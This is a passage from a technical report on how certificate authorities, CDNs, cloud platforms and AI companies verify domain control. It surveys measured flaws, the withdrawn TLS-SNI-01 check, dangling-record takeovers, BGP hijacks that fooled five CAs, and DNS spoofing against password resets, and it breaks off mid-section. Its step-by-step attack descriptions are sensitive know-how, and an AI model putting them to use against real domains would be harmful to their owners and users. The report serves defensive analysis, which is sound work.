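An attacker who can forge DNS answers can defeat any of the three methods. For the file check, the attacker gives the CA the address of their own server. For the DNS check, the attacker forges the TXT record. The attacker doesn't have to break into Northmere, and its real DNS records never change.

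The attacker might also get into Northmere's account at its registrar, the company through which it registered the domain, and change the records there. The certificate specialist Ryan Sleevi raised this risk in *Protection against BGP hijacking*, a discussion opened by Le Bihan (2022). Sleevi noted that restricting CAs to DNS checks would stop attackers from hijacking the web server's traffic, but that many registrars let customers reset a forgotten password. If the registrar emails the reset link, the security of the DNS check could again depend on a mailbox.

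Even when the DNS answers are correct, the CA's request crosses networks that neither the CA nor Northmere runs. *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security* (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker) explains that an attacker who diverts either the request or the DNS queries that precede it can trick a CA into issuing a certificate. Attackers can divert this traffic with BGP hijacks, which researchers have used to obtain certificates. The DNS check doesn't depend on the route to the web server, but it still depends on the route to the name servers.

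The assumption about access can fail without any attack on the network. Some web servers let ordinary users write to the folder that ACME tests, so any of them could obtain a certificate for the whole site's name. A hosting company can always pass the check for its customers' domains, and Barnes concedes that nothing can be done about a dishonest host.

Redirects can create a less obvious weakness. Suppose Northmere's website redirects requests for missing pages to a marketing agency's site, and someone at the agency orders a certificate for northmere.example. When the CA requests the file from Northmere's server, the file isn't there, so the server redirects the CA to the agency's site, which returns the right file. CAs don't have to follow redirects, but Let's Encrypt follows up to ten in a row because many honest customers keep their challenge files on a central server.

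The assumption that a check's result remains true over time depends less on technology than the other three. It matters most when a provider relies on the same check for years.

### When a cloud or AI company borrows the check

A cloud or AI company that verifies northmere.example runs much the same test as a CA, usually with a TXT record. When the test passes, a CA issues a certificate, and a false certificate is of little use until the attacker also draws visitors to a server that presents it. An AI company instead changes what the account may do in the company's own systems, such as letting it block new Claude organisations, so an attacker who passes the test needs no further hijacking.

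Owners are also less likely to notice a false claim. CAs generally record their certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs, where Northmere could spot one it had not requested. No such log exists for domain claims at AI companies. The TXT record is public, but if the attacker forged the DNS answer, Northmere would not find the record in its zone because it was never there.

The CA/Browser Forum's rules apply only to CAs, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that breaks them. Nobody has comparable power over how OpenAI or Anthropic checks a domain. The closest thing to a common standard is the guidance that Sahib and colleagues are writing within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It was still a draft in June 2026, and even the final version will only be advice.

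Without shared rules, practice varies a lot. *A Survey of Domain Control Validation Techniques using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software code, uses a DNS label containing the customer's name, along with a value that expires after seven days. Google Workspace puts a 68-character value at the domain itself. DocuSign, an electronic-signature company, asks for a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another, instead of a TXT record.

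#### Tokens and labels

Under the IETF guidance, the evidence of domain control is that the provider issued a particular token and that token then appeared at the domain. A matching token alone is not enough, because the record is public as soon as the customer publishes it. If tokens are too short, an attacker can keep requesting new ones until one matches a record already at the domain. With six-digit codes, this would take about a million requests on average.

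Sahib and colleagues recommend placing the record under a label that names the service, such as _example_service-challenge. OpenAI instead tells customers to put it at the domain itself, a technique they call "very common but unfortunate". All the records there share one name, so Northmere cannot give a junior administrator permission to edit only OpenAI's record.

The _acme-challenge label in Anthropic's 2025 instructions at least separated the record from the others, but an employee with permission to add Anthropic's record there could also have used that permission to get a certificate. Some customers could not have followed the instructions because they already had a CNAME at _acme-challenge, and DNS does not allow a TXT record beside a CNAME at the same name. Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver websites for others, have customers place a CNAME there so that the companies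 can renew certificates automatically.

A clear label also helps against dishonest services. Suppose a company offers Northmere a free website scan if Northmere first verifies its domain. The company secretly asks an AI provider to verify northmere.example for its own account, receives a token and gives it to Northmere as part of the scan. Once Northmere publishes the record, the AI provider links the domain to the scanning company's account. Binding the token to an account does not prevent this, because the company requested the token for its own account. Northmere's best protection is to notice which provider issued the token. A careful administrator should notice this with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the values they issue start with the provider's name.

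#### Checks that last

The guidance distinguishes one-off validation, after which the customer can delete the record, from persistent validation, in which the record stays in place and the provider may check it again. A later check is weaker evidence than the first. The record may still be there because Northmere wants it, because someone forgot to remove it, or because a new owner copied the old records. A lasting record is also easier to forge, since anyone can read the answer the provider expects. An attacker on the network path could keep showing it to the provider even after Northmere deleted it. The guidance recommends that providers verify DNS signatures and, where a domain has none, compare answers from several places.

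Sahib and colleagues accept persistent validation only if the provider ties it to a particular customer account and doesn't treat the token's presence as sufficient proof. They also require the provider to explain clearly how to revoke validation by removing the record, including how often it checks again. OpenAI's completed verifications never expire, so deleting the record revokes nothing unless OpenAI checks again.

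### Reuse, sale and lapse

CAs also rely on old results, but only up to a limit. Validation reuse lets a CA issue further certificates on the basis of an earlier check, which saves work for everyone. The maximum age of the check depends on when the CA issues the new certificate:

| Date of the new certificate | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
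| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 10 days |

Suppose Northmere passes a check on 1 December 2026 and sells northmere.example a week later. Its CA could keep issuing it certificates for the domain through 14 March 2027, when the check would be 103 days old. The 100-day limit would prevent this from 15 March. Some of the certificates already issued would remain valid after that, even though Northmere no longer had any right to the domain.

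A CA must generally revoke a certificate within five days of learning that the customer no longer has the legal right to use the domain name, but someone has to tell the CA. The shorter limits work even if nobody reports the sale, so they are probably the better protection.

CAs can also use a TXT record that stays in place, and the rules for this method show how a provider could limit the risks. The record names both the CA and the customer's account, and can include an end date. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to rely on each check of the record for no more than 10 days, so if the buyer of northmere.example removes the record, Northmere's authorisation soon runs out.

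A seller's claim to a domain at an AI company may outlast the domain's sale. Anthropic, like OpenAI in most cases, prevents other customers from verifying a domain that one customer has already claimed. This stops a stranger who registers a lapsed domain from simply taking over the previous owner's claim. But it can also prevent an honest buyer from verifying the domain, and the buyer may find that Northmere still holds the claim and can block the buyer's staff from creating Claude organisations with their new email addresses. In *Domain verification not working despite DNS record propagation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that they could not verify a domain because it was still tied to their own closed account.

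Sahib and colleagues warn that when a domain's new owner replaces the old one, a provider might treat the new owner's check as a reactivation of the old account and hand over whatever the previous customer stored there. It is safer to release the domain from the old account, attach it to a new one and keep the two customers' data apart.

A lapsed domain can also help an impostor who doesn't want the old account. If Northmere went out of business and let its domain expire, someone else could register it and apply for a security model from an address at a domain that had belonged to a real security firm for years. They would pass a file, DNS or email check because they would control the domain. To catch this, a provider has to compare the domain's registration history with what it knows about the firm. The IETF guidance allows providers to watch for changes of ownership and ask for a new token,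 but does not require it. A new token would not expose this impostor, who could publish it as easily as Northmere once did.

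## Measured flaws in cloud platforms' own domain checks

A platform can publish a sound procedure for checking domains but skip it or carry it out badly. Researchers test for this by opening accounts and trying to claim domains they have not shown they control. Most of these tests have covered web hosting companies, including content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of websites on servers close to visitors.

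### Forty-five content delivery networks

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN*, tested 45 CDNs, where earlier studies had covered between 9 and 30. A new CDN customer enters a domain name and the address of the web server that holds the original pages. The customer then publishes a CNAME record that points the domain to a name assigned by the CDN. Lin and colleagues argue that the CDN should check the domain at two stages:

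1. When a customer adds a domain, the CDN should check that the customer controls it.
2. When a visitor's request arrives, the CDN should check that the two site names in it match. An encrypted web request names the site once while setting up the connection, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), and again inside the encrypted part, in the Host header.

A CDN that leaves out either check makes certain attacks possible:

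| Attack | What the CDN fails to check | What the attacker gains | CDNs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain fronting | That the two names match | Traffic to the attacker's server looks like traffic to a respected site | 40 |
| Domain borrowing | That the customer controls the domain | Requests sent straight to the CDN under a respected name reach the attacker's server | 24 |
| Domain takeover | The same, for a domain whose DNS still points to the CDN | The domain's ordinary visitors | 19 |

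Of the 45 CDNs, 43 had at least one of these weaknesses. That total is a poor measure of customer checks because much of it comes from fronting, which doesn't require an attacker to claim anyone else's domain. The relevant failures are borrowing and takeover, each of which affected roughly half the CDNs.

To test for takeover, the researchers opened two accounts at each CDN. They set up a domain with the first, cancelled the service without deleting the DNS record, and tried to claim the domain with the second.

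According to the paper's abstract, 39 CDNs perform no verification, but the paper's provider-by-provider list has 19 with no check, 18 with some check and seven unknown, and omits one CDN. The lower figure seems more reliable. At least eight CDNs that asked customers for a DNS record, including Cloudflare, were still open to takeover.

Some CDNs had a flawed safeguard against strangers taking over abandoned domains. A stranger who claimed one should have received a new CNAME target, so that the old DNS record led nowhere. Kuocai and Yundun assigned random-looking targets but derived them from the domain name, so the stranger got the same target as the previous customer. Edgio and Cachefly did assign different targets, but pointed them all to one shared name, which sent visitors to whoever had most recently claimed the domain.

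#### Entangled checks

The paper's title uses the word "entangled" without defining it. The word best fits the findings on multi-CDN services, which resell the networks of several CDNs, so a weak domain check at one company can let someone bypass another's. Baidu, for example, requires a DNS token. KuaikuaiCloud resells Baidu's network and assigns domains the same CNAME targets as Baidu does, but once one customer has verified a domain at KuaikuaiCloud, another account can claim it too. Suppose Northmere verified its domain at KuaikuaiCloud, moved to Baidu and later cancelled, leaving its DNS record in place. A stranger could then take over the domain through KuaikuaiCloud without facing Baidu's check. Few domains will have that exact history, but choosing a careful CDN would not have protected their owners.

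Request checks can fail in the same way. Amazon's CloudFront banned domain fronting in 2018, but Lin and colleagues could still do it through AligeCDN, which uses CloudFront's servers.

#### How many names were exposed

Lin and colleagues scanned 89 million subdomains of the million most popular domains and found 337,284 on the 45 CDNs. Almost all (98.6%) were on a CDN with at least one weakness, but only 1,449 were abandoned names on CDNs where a stranger could take them over. Of those, 244 were under the 50,000 most popular domains.

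The researchers also found 20,296 subdomains that a CDN would serve even though their DNS records did not point to that CDN. They count these as borrowed. Some probably are, but a subdomain might have the same mismatch because its owner keeps a second CDN in reserve.

These numbers measure the opportunity for abuse, not how often attackers use it. They also leave out CDNs that the researchers could not join, such as Akamai, whose customer check they did not test. Slashdot's *'Underminr' CDN Vulnerability Hides Malicious Traffic Behind Trusted Domains* relays a separate 2026 report that attackers abuse shared CDN servers by connecting to one customer's address while naming another customer's site. Both names in the request match, so the comparison that Lin and colleagues recommend would not catch this.

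#### What the vendors said

Twelve CDNs confirmed the findings. Six of them, including Fastly and Edgio, have fixed the flaws, according to the abstract. ChinaNetCenter was working on a solution. Netlify saw no direct security implications for its platform. Baidu, Bunny, Cachefly and UCloud acknowledged the problem but said they were "not responsible" for how customers configure their services.

That reply is partly reasonable when a customer forgets to delete a DNS record, but it doesn't apply to domain borrowing, because the domain's owner may never have been the CDN's customer and so had nothing to configure.

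Most CDNs also could not have relied on knowing who the attacker was, because twenty-one of them required only a working email address to open an account. Six, including ChinaNetCenter and UCloud, verified customers' identities with a bank card, but those two still let customers add domains without showing that they controlled them.

### When a company cancels a service but keeps the DNS record

Suppose Northmere rents a small website to demonstrate a product:

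1. The cloud company names the site northmere-demo.cloudhost.example.
2. Northmere publishes a CNAME record that makes demo.northmere.example an alias for that name.
3. A year later Northmere cancels the site. The cloud company releases the name, but nobody at Northmere deletes the CNAME record.
4. A stranger opens an account and asks for a site called northmere-demo. The name is free, so the cloud company assigns it.
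5. Anyone who visits demo.northmere.example now reaches the stranger's site.

The leftover record is a dangling DNS record. The stranger has not broken into anything, and DNS signatures do not help, because the record really is Northmere's. The stranger can also pass a file-based check for demo.northmere.example and get a certificate for it. A record that points to an IP address can dangle too. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) describes how an attacker can rent cloud addresses in quick succession until they get the one in the record.

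An impostor applying to an AI company could not normally use this site to pass a TXT check on northmere.example. But Anthropic accepts a firm's own website as evidence for some items, and a page at demo.northmere.example would look like part of Northmere's website.

Other dangling records are more dangerous. *Welcome to Danglegeddon*, published in 2026 by the security company Silent Push, explains that whoever claims the target of a dangling mail record can receive the organisation's email, which would be enough to pass an email check. An attacker who exploits a dangling name-server record controls every name in that part of the domain and can publish TXT records there. Silent Push found 221 dangling CNAME records, 10 dangling mail records and a dangling name-server record at one US federal agency.

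Criminals use this technique. In February 2025, Infoblox, another security company, noticed suspicious pages on a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The subdomain was an alias for a website name on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the attackers had taken over that name. Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* reports that the same group, active since at least 2023, also hijacked subdomains of organisations such as Deloitte and UNICEF to send visitors to scams and malware. Infoblox rates the group's activity as "uncommon", so known abuse appears much rarer than the number of dangling records would allow.

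### Who asks for a token now, and whether it has helped

A cloud company can prevent the takeover at step 4 of the example by refusing to connect demo.northmere.example until the new customer publishes a token in Northmere's DNS. Several large companies now require something similar, but often for only some of their products.

On Azure's App Service, which hosts web applications, customers can publish a verification ID in a TXT record. Microsoft sees no immediate risk of takeover if a site is gone but this record remains. Microsoft says another Azure feature stops strangers from reusing the released names of public addresses. Yet Silent Push took over abandoned names on Azure's Blob Storage, a file-storage service.

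Since 12 March 2026, Amazon has let customers choose names for their storage areas, or buckets, that outsiders cannot claim. CYFIRMA's *Dead Infrastructure Hijacking* notes that this is optional and does not protect existing buckets. Red Sift, which sells a service for finding dangling records, says Amazon acknowledges having no universal domain verification.

It's hard to tell whether takeovers have fallen, because the available studies tested different things:

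- APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) covers 165 hosting services between December 2021 and July 2022. Researchers found 65 of them vulnerable and confirmed 10,351 exposed names under the million most popular domains. More than 200 new ones appeared each week.
- Lin and colleagues' 1,449 names came from CDNs alone, so the lower number is not evidence of a decline.
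- In 2026 Silent Push examined 12,500 domains and found about 16,000 dangling subdomains. It automated the takeover of 4,000, while providers' safeguards protected about 5,000.

Silent Push's figures suggest that safeguards now stop many takeovers, but that many names remain exposed. Its sample included only organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws, which may maintain their records better than most. On the other hand, the company sells a tool for finding dangling records. It describes only four takeovers in detail, so it is unclear whether its staff claimed all 4,000 names. It also estimates that takeovers could cost the pharmaceutical industry hundreds of billions of dollars, which is hard to believe because the company concedes that a hijacked subdomain is only a foothold.

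The effort needed for an attack has probably fallen faster than the number of exposed names. Silent Push used the Claude model Opus 5 to write scripts that matched the domains to vulnerable providers, and had a working takeover script within hours. The model also helped Silent Push find providers that were not marked as vulnerable on any public list.

### Checks that nobody repeats

A token can show who controls a domain today, but the domain may have a different owner next year. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) measured how often a link between a domain and another system outlives the ownership it was based on. They call these outdated links zombies.

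| System | When it checks the domain | Share of links that were zombies |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificates, for newly created domains | At issue, with an expiry date | 2.7% |
| Maven Central, a library of Java software | Once | 15% |
| Ethereum Name Service, records stored on the blockchain | Once | 24% |
| Ethereum Name Service, records left in DNS | At every use | None, by design |

The Ethereum Name Service connects names to cryptocurrency wallets. Maven Central lets anyone who proves control of a domain publish software under its name. The three systems attract different users, so their domain checks may not explain the whole difference. Still, expiry dates clearly matter for certificates, because CAs had revoked only 4.3% of the zombie ones.

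Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also found 214 zombie namespaces at Maven Central where somebody had published software after the domain was re-registered. Each case could be an attack or the previous owner continuing to publish. They did not measure AI companies, but OpenAI's domain verifications, which never expire, resemble Maven Central's more than they resemble certificates.

### Google Workspace in 2024

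In the summer of 2024, attackers passed a sign-up check at Google using email addresses they did not control. KrebsOnSecurity's *Crooks Bypassed Google's Email Verification to Create Workspace Accounts, Access 3rd-Party Services* (2024) reports Google's explanation. People could start a trial of Workspace, Google's suite for organisations, after verifying an email address, although some services, such as Gmail, also required proof that they controlled the domain. The attackers sent a specially constructed request that used one address for the account and a different address to verify the token.

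An attacker could have asked for a Workspace account as anna@northmere.example but completed the email check from their own mailbox. Google would then have treated Anna's address as verified. If Anna had an account on another website, the attacker could have chosen "Sign in with Google" there, and the website would have trusted Google and let them in. Google told one victim that somebody appeared to have entered his Dropbox account this way.

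Google counted "a few thousand" Workspace accounts created without domain verification. It said the activity began in late June and that it fixed the flaw within 72 hours of discovering it. A commenter on the article, who claimed to be a victim, disputed this, saying that the attacks began in early June and that Google took about a month to resolve a bug report from 7 June. Nobody has confirmed the comment, but the 72-hour figure leaves out any time the flaw existed before Google counted it as discovered, which could be weeks.

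The mistake was in Google's software, which did not tie the answer to the address being tested. Google said the attackers had not used the accounts to abuse its own services, so the people harmed were at other companies, which could not tell that Google's check had failed.

### The certificate check that Let's Encrypt withdrew

In January 2018, Let's Encrypt offered a check called TLS-SNI-01 alongside its file and DNS checks. The CA gave the applicant a token, and the applicant made a temporary certificate for an invented name based on the token, such as 773c7d.13445a.acme.invalid. The CA then connected to the applicant's web server and asked for the site with that name. The applicant passed if the server presented the temporary certificate.

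This worked if everyone who could install a certificate on the server had authority over its websites. Frans Rosén of the security company Detectify discovered that this was not true at some large hosting companies. Let's Encrypt's *2018.01.09 Issue with TLS-SNI-01 and Shared Hosting Infrastructure* (2018) explains that at least two of them put many customers on one address and let each upload certificates for any name. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

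1. The attacker rents space at the hosting company that Northmere uses, on the same address.
2. The attacker asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for northmere.example and receives a token.
3. The attacker uploads the temporary certificate to their own hosting account.
4. Let's Encrypt looks up northmere.example, connects to the shared address and asks for the invented name.
5. The server presents the attacker's certificate, and Let's Encrypt concludes that the attacker controls northmere.example.

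Let's Encrypt disabled the check soon after Rosén's report on 9 January. It first hoped to restore the check and block only the vulnerable hosts, but it dropped that plan two days later because it had found too many, according to Let's Encrypt's *2018.01.11 Update Regarding ACME TLS-SNI and Shared Hosting Infrastructure* (2018). For a limited time, accounts that already had a certificate for a domain could use the check to renew it, and Let's Encrypt planned exceptions for large providers that were not vulnerable.

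Böck (2018), in *Cloud provider vulnerability causes Let's Encrypt to disable SNI domain validation*, thought the cloud providers were clearly at fault, which seems a little harsh. No visitor would request a name ending in .invalid, so a hosting company had little reason to stop customers from uploading certificates for one. The upload became dangerous only because a CA treated it as evidence of domain control.

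### A gap between companies

All these failures arose because one party relied on another for security. Let's Encrypt relied on hosting companies to control which names their customers could use, and Dropbox relied on Google to check an email address. Cloud companies rely on customers to delete dangling records, while customers assume that nobody else can claim their old names. These weaknesses can therefore remain even when each company follows its own rules.

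Lin and colleagues report that CloudFront asks new customers for a certificate instead of a DNS token to verify their domain, so a CA does the actual check. An attacker could register a domain, get a certificate and return the domain for a refund. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues put the cost of this at as little as $0.10. If Northmere later registered the same domain, the attacker would still hold a valid certificate for it until it expired or a CA revoked it.

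The aliases through which CDNs renew customers' certificates can create a similar gap, because a CA can see that an alias exists but not which of the CDN's customers is requesting the certificate. Sahib and colleagues would therefore require the CDN to put a unique token in each customer's alias and record which customer it belongs to. Their survey of current practice shows such a token in Fastly's aliases, but Akamai's all point to one fixed target, so Akamai has to connect the customer to the domain in some other way.

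The hosting platform is usually best placed to fix this flaw, because it knows when one customer leaves and when another asks for the same name. The domain's owner can help by deleting the DNS record before cancelling the service, but has to remember to do so every time. An AI company has little influence over what either of them does. To check whether an applicant controls northmere.example, it should issue its own token and look for it in DNS, instead of relying on a Google login or a working website at that name.

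## Experiments that defeated domain checks by hijacking internet routes

Even if a provider issues its own token and looks it up correctly, the lookup still crosses networks that the provider does not control. Researchers have hijacked this kind of traffic in live experiments and passed domain checks without touching the domain owner's servers.

### Why a false route wins

Routers follow the most specific prefix they have accepted, so an attacker can win Northmere's traffic by announcing a smaller block than Northmere's hosting company does. Suppose the hosting company announces 203.0.112.0/23 and the attacker announces 203.0.113.0/24, the half that contains Northmere's server. Routers compare addresses in binary, and here only the third of the four numbers matters:

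| | Third number in binary | Digits the prefix fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company's prefix, 203.0.112.0/23 | 0111000, then either 0 or 1 | 23 |
| Attacker's prefix, 203.0.113.0/24 | 01110001 | 24 |
| Northmere's server, 203.0.113.10 | 01110001 | |

The server's address matches 24 bits of the attacker's prefix and only 23 of the hosting company's, so routers send its traffic to the attacker, however far away they are. Another customer at 203.0.112.10 is unaffected, because only the /23 covers that address.

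*Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2020) describes how Pakistan Telecom diverted YouTube's traffic in 2008. YouTube announced 208.65.152.0/22, and Pakistan Telecom announced the longer prefix 208.65.153.0/24 to block the site inside Pakistan. The longer prefix spread to other countries, so the block affected viewers around the world.

If the hosting company had announced the /24 itself, the attacker would have needed a /25, which many networks discard. The attacker could then only announce the same /24 and compete for traffic. According to Sun and colleagues, two rules usually decide how a network chooses between equal prefixes. It prefers a route through a customer, who pays it, to one through a peer, with which it exchanges traffic for free, and it likes a route through a provider, which it has to pay, least of all. If that doesn't settle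 the matter, it takes the shortest path. Here is an invented example with three networks:

| Network | Route to the hosting company | Route to the attacker | Where Northmere's traffic goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Through a provider, 4 networks long | Through a provider, 2 networks long | Attacker (shorter) |
| B | Through a provider, 2 networks long | Through a provider, 3 networks long | Hosting company (shorter) |
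| C | Through a customer, 4 networks long | Through a provider, 2 networks long | Hosting company (the customer pays) |

A CA in network A would send its request to the attacker, while a CA in B or C would reach Northmere.

A more-specific hijack captures nearly all the traffic, but it also cuts off Northmere's website for nearly everyone, so people soon notice. An equal-prefix hijack leaves the site working for much of the internet, and the attacker only needs to capture traffic from the part where the CA is.

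### Certificates from five CAs

Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, used hijacks like these to get real certificates. A BGP announcement lists the networks along a route, ending with the origin, which is the network where the addresses are supposed to be. An attacker can forge this list, so the researchers tested five attacks:

| Attack | Traffic captured | Works against a /24 | Origin looks correct |
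|---|---|---|---|
| More-specific prefix | Nearly all | No | No |
| Equal prefix | Some | Yes | No |
| More-specific prefix with a forged link to the victim | Nearly all | No | Yes |
| Equal prefix with a forged link to the victim | Less | Yes | Yes |
| Path poisoning | Nearly all | No | Yes |

With a forged link, the attacker announces a false direct connection to the victim's network instead of posing as the origin. This evades monitoring that checks only the origin. It also makes the path one network longer, so the attacker loses some traffic when both networks announce the same prefix.

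In path poisoning, the attacker announces a more specific prefix and adds every network on a real route to the victim to the announcement's list of networks. A network discards any announcement that lists its own number, because accepting it could send traffic in circles. The listed networks therefore keep their old route, and the attacker can use them to pass intercepted traffic to the victim. The attacker needs at least two providers, one to bring the traffic in and another to carry it onward.

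#### The set-up

Birge-Lee and colleagues avoided harming anyone by playing both sides. They registered domains solely for the experiment and hosted them on addresses from PEERING, a research testbed that lets academics make real BGP announcements. The victim's server, in Ohio, reached the internet through a regional network in Los Angeles. The attacker's server, in London, used an exchange point in Amsterdam, where many networks connect to one another. The basic test went as follows:

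1. The victim's side announced a /23 that contained the website.
2. The attacker's side announced a /24 within it that also contained the website.
3. The researchers waited several minutes for the false route to spread, then ordered a certificate.
4. The CA's request or email went to the attacker's server, which let the researchers complete the check.

All five CAs issued a certificate:

| CA | Method attacked | Time to issue |
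|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | File | 35 seconds |
| Comodo | Email | 51 seconds |
| GlobalSign | Email | 4 minutes |
| Symantec | Email | 6 minutes |
| GoDaddy | File | Under 10 minutes |

No staff at any of the CAs looked at the order. The longer times are mostly due to the time the researchers took to fill in web forms.

The researchers used the plain more-specific hijack against every CA because it is the easiest to detect. They reasoned that a CA which missed it had no defence against hijacks and would miss subtler ones too. This doesn't quite follow, because a CA that checked from several places could get the same false answer everywhere during a more-specific hijack but might still catch an equal-prefix one. The victim's server logs are better evidence, because a CA that checked from several places would have sent requests from several addresses, and none did.

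#### The stealthier attacks

The researchers tried the equal-prefix and path-poisoning attacks on a chosen CA rather than all five. For the equal-prefix attack, they announced the victim's /23 from Amsterdam and sent test messages to find out which networks had accepted the false route. They then obtained a certificate from a CA in the hijacked part of the internet.

For path poisoning, the researchers simulated a visitor whose browser kept sending encrypted requests to the website. The attacker's server passed all traffic on to the victim except the CA's request, which it answered itself. Once the attacker had the certificate, it could read the visitor's requests without interrupting the connection. The paper's fastest time from the false announcement to reading the traffic was 35 seconds. In the team's preliminary report, *Using BGP to Acquire Bogus TLS Certificates*, the same kind of attack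 took under 12 minutes against Let's Encrypt and Symantec. Network operators may take hours to act on a suspicious route, so either attack could finish before they respond. A hijack this brief could also be enough to obtain one of OpenAI's permanent domain verifications.

The experiment favoured the attacker because the researchers were entitled to use the addresses they hijacked, and both the victim and the attacker announced them through the same testbed. Networks that check who may announce a prefix therefore had little reason to reject the false route. A criminal would have to find a neighbouring network that accepts announcements for somebody else's addresses. The experiment therefore shows what a CA does after a successful hijack, but provides much less evidence of how often a hijack would succeed.

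### How many domains were exposed

Birge-Lee and colleagues collected 1.8 million certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, all issued between March and August 2017. They looked up each domain's address and used a large carrier's routing table to find the prefix that contained it when the CA issued the certificate. For 72% of the certificates, or about 1.3 million, the prefix was shorter than a /24, so an attacker could have announced a more specific one.

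The estimate is based only on prefix length. It doesn't account for whether the owner had published a ROA or whether nearby networks would have filtered out the false route, so fewer than 72% of the domains may have been vulnerable to a given attacker. It also leaves out name servers, which could have been in a larger block even when the website was in a /24. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) later added attacks on name servers to the model.

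Northmere could do little about this itself, because the network hosting its website decides which prefix to announce. If every website had its own /24, routers around the world would have to store far more routes.

For equal-prefix hijacks, the researchers estimated each domain's resilience, meaning the chance that a CA would still reach the real server:

resilience = routes to the victim ÷ (routes to the victim + routes to the attacker)

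The formula counts only the routes that the CA's network ranks as equally best. If two of these routes lead to Northmere and one leads to the attacker, the resilience is 2 ÷ 3, and the attack has a one-in-three chance of success. If they all lead to the attacker, the resilience is zero.

The researchers applied this calculation to ten leading CAs and the 12,992 networks that hosted the domains, treating every other network as a possible attacker. For half of the domains, an attacker who picked a CA at random would succeed at least 43% of the time, and one who picked the CA that best suited the attack would succeed at least 70% of the time. The 70% figure is described as an average in the paper's introduction, but it is a median.

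Resilience depended heavily on the CA. Averaged over all the domains, Let's Encrypt had a resilience of 0.887 and Comodo only 0.217, largely because Let's Encrypt had better connections to the biggest carriers. Any CA can issue a certificate for any domain unless the owner forbids it with a CAA record, so an attacker who could not fool Let's Encrypt could try Comodo.

An impostor who wants OpenAI to verify Northmere's domain has no such choice, because OpenAI does the lookup itself. The attack has to work against whichever network that lookup comes from. For equal-prefix hijacks, the 43% figure is therefore a better guide than the 70% one, although both describe CAs in 2017 and OpenAI's connections could be much better or worse.

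### Web servers, mail servers and name servers

An attacker can defeat a file check with a false route to the web server, or an email check with one to the mail server. A false route to the name servers can defeat all three methods, since each depends on DNS.

Birge-Lee and colleagues tested this by hijacking traffic to their own name server and answering it from a false one. When the CA looked up the website's address, the false name server returned the attacker's address, and the CA sent its file request or email there. The results above for the five CAs cover only file and email checks. But an attacker who can falsify one DNS answer can falsify another, so checking a TXT record should be no safer unless the domain owner signs its DNS records and the verifier checks the signatures.

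This attack is the most relevant to AI companies because they mostly check TXT records. Northmere might keep its website in a well-protected /24 while an outside company runs its name servers from a /20. An impostor applying to OpenAI would ignore the website and hijack the name servers' /24 within that /20.

An attacker can also pass a domain check without hijacking a route. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), a study of name servers that let strangers change their records, explains that an attacker could briefly change a website's address to pass a file check, or add the requested record to pass a DNS check.

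#### Attacking the verifier's side

The reply from Northmere's server must travel back to the CA, so the attacker can hijack the CA's addresses instead of Northmere's. The attacker intercepts the reply, replaces its contents with what the CA expects and sends it on. Of the five CAs, only Comodo ran its checks from an address in a /24. GlobalSign's was in a /11, a block of about two million addresses. Birge-Lee and colleagues recommended that CAs move their checking machines into /24s, which is realistic because there are few CAs.

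The researchers also tried to make a false route visible to almost nobody but the verifier. They announced it only to Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, and got a certificate from a test CA they had set up in one of the carrier's customer networks. They repeated the test with the CA inside Microsoft's network, announcing the route only to that network. It had just ten customer networks, all owned by Microsoft, so outside monitoring would probably have missed the hijack.

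Microsoft runs one of the largest clouds, and an AI company may well do its domain lookups from a cloud. An attacker who got that cloud's network to accept a false route might fool the AI company while Northmere's website kept working for everyone else. Browsers don't trust the test CA, so this part shows that the route works but not that the attack would succeed against a commercial verifier.

### Taking over accounts at cloud companies

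An attacker could skip the domain check and take over an account that has already passed it. Dai, Jeitner and colleagues (2021) studied this in *The Hijackers Guide To The Galaxy*, looking at domain registrars, cloud companies, CAs and the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses. They focused on "off-path" attackers, who do not sit between the company and its customer and so cannot normally read the traffic between them.

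The attack abuses password recovery. Against Northmere's cloud account, it would work like this:

1. The attacker finds or guesses the email address on the account, such as admin@northmere.example.
2. The attacker asks the cloud company to reset the password.
3. The cloud company's mail server needs to know where to deliver the message, so it asks a resolver, a machine that looks up names in DNS and remembers the answers.
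4. The attacker gets a false answer into the resolver, giving the address of the attacker's own mail server.
5. The cloud company emails the reset link to the attacker, who sets a new password.

Dai and colleagues tested three ways to carry out step 4:

- **Route hijack:** the attacker announces a false route for a short time, intercepts the resolver's query or the reply to it, and supplies a false answer.
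- **Port guessing:** a false answer must match two 16-digit binary numbers in the query, which allows 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A side effect of how some machines limit error messages can reveal one of the numbers. That leaves 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possibilities, few enough to send them all.
- **Forged fragment:** a long answer may travel in two pieces, with both numbers in the first. The attacker sends a false second piece in advance, and the resolver joins it to the genuine first piece.

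Only the first method requires control of a network. Anyone who can send packets with a forged source address can use the other two.

#### How they tested without robbing anyone

The researchers split the test in two so that they never reset a real customer's password. To test the companies, they opened 20 accounts at each company using their own domains and tried to plant false answers about those domains. To test customers, they set up their own resolver and tried to plant false answers about the customers' real domains. They bought a block of 1,024 addresses for $20,000 and made their false BGP announcements only to their own network.

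The 14 cloud companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, IBM and Oracle. The provider-by-provider results show how many companies of each kind were vulnerable:

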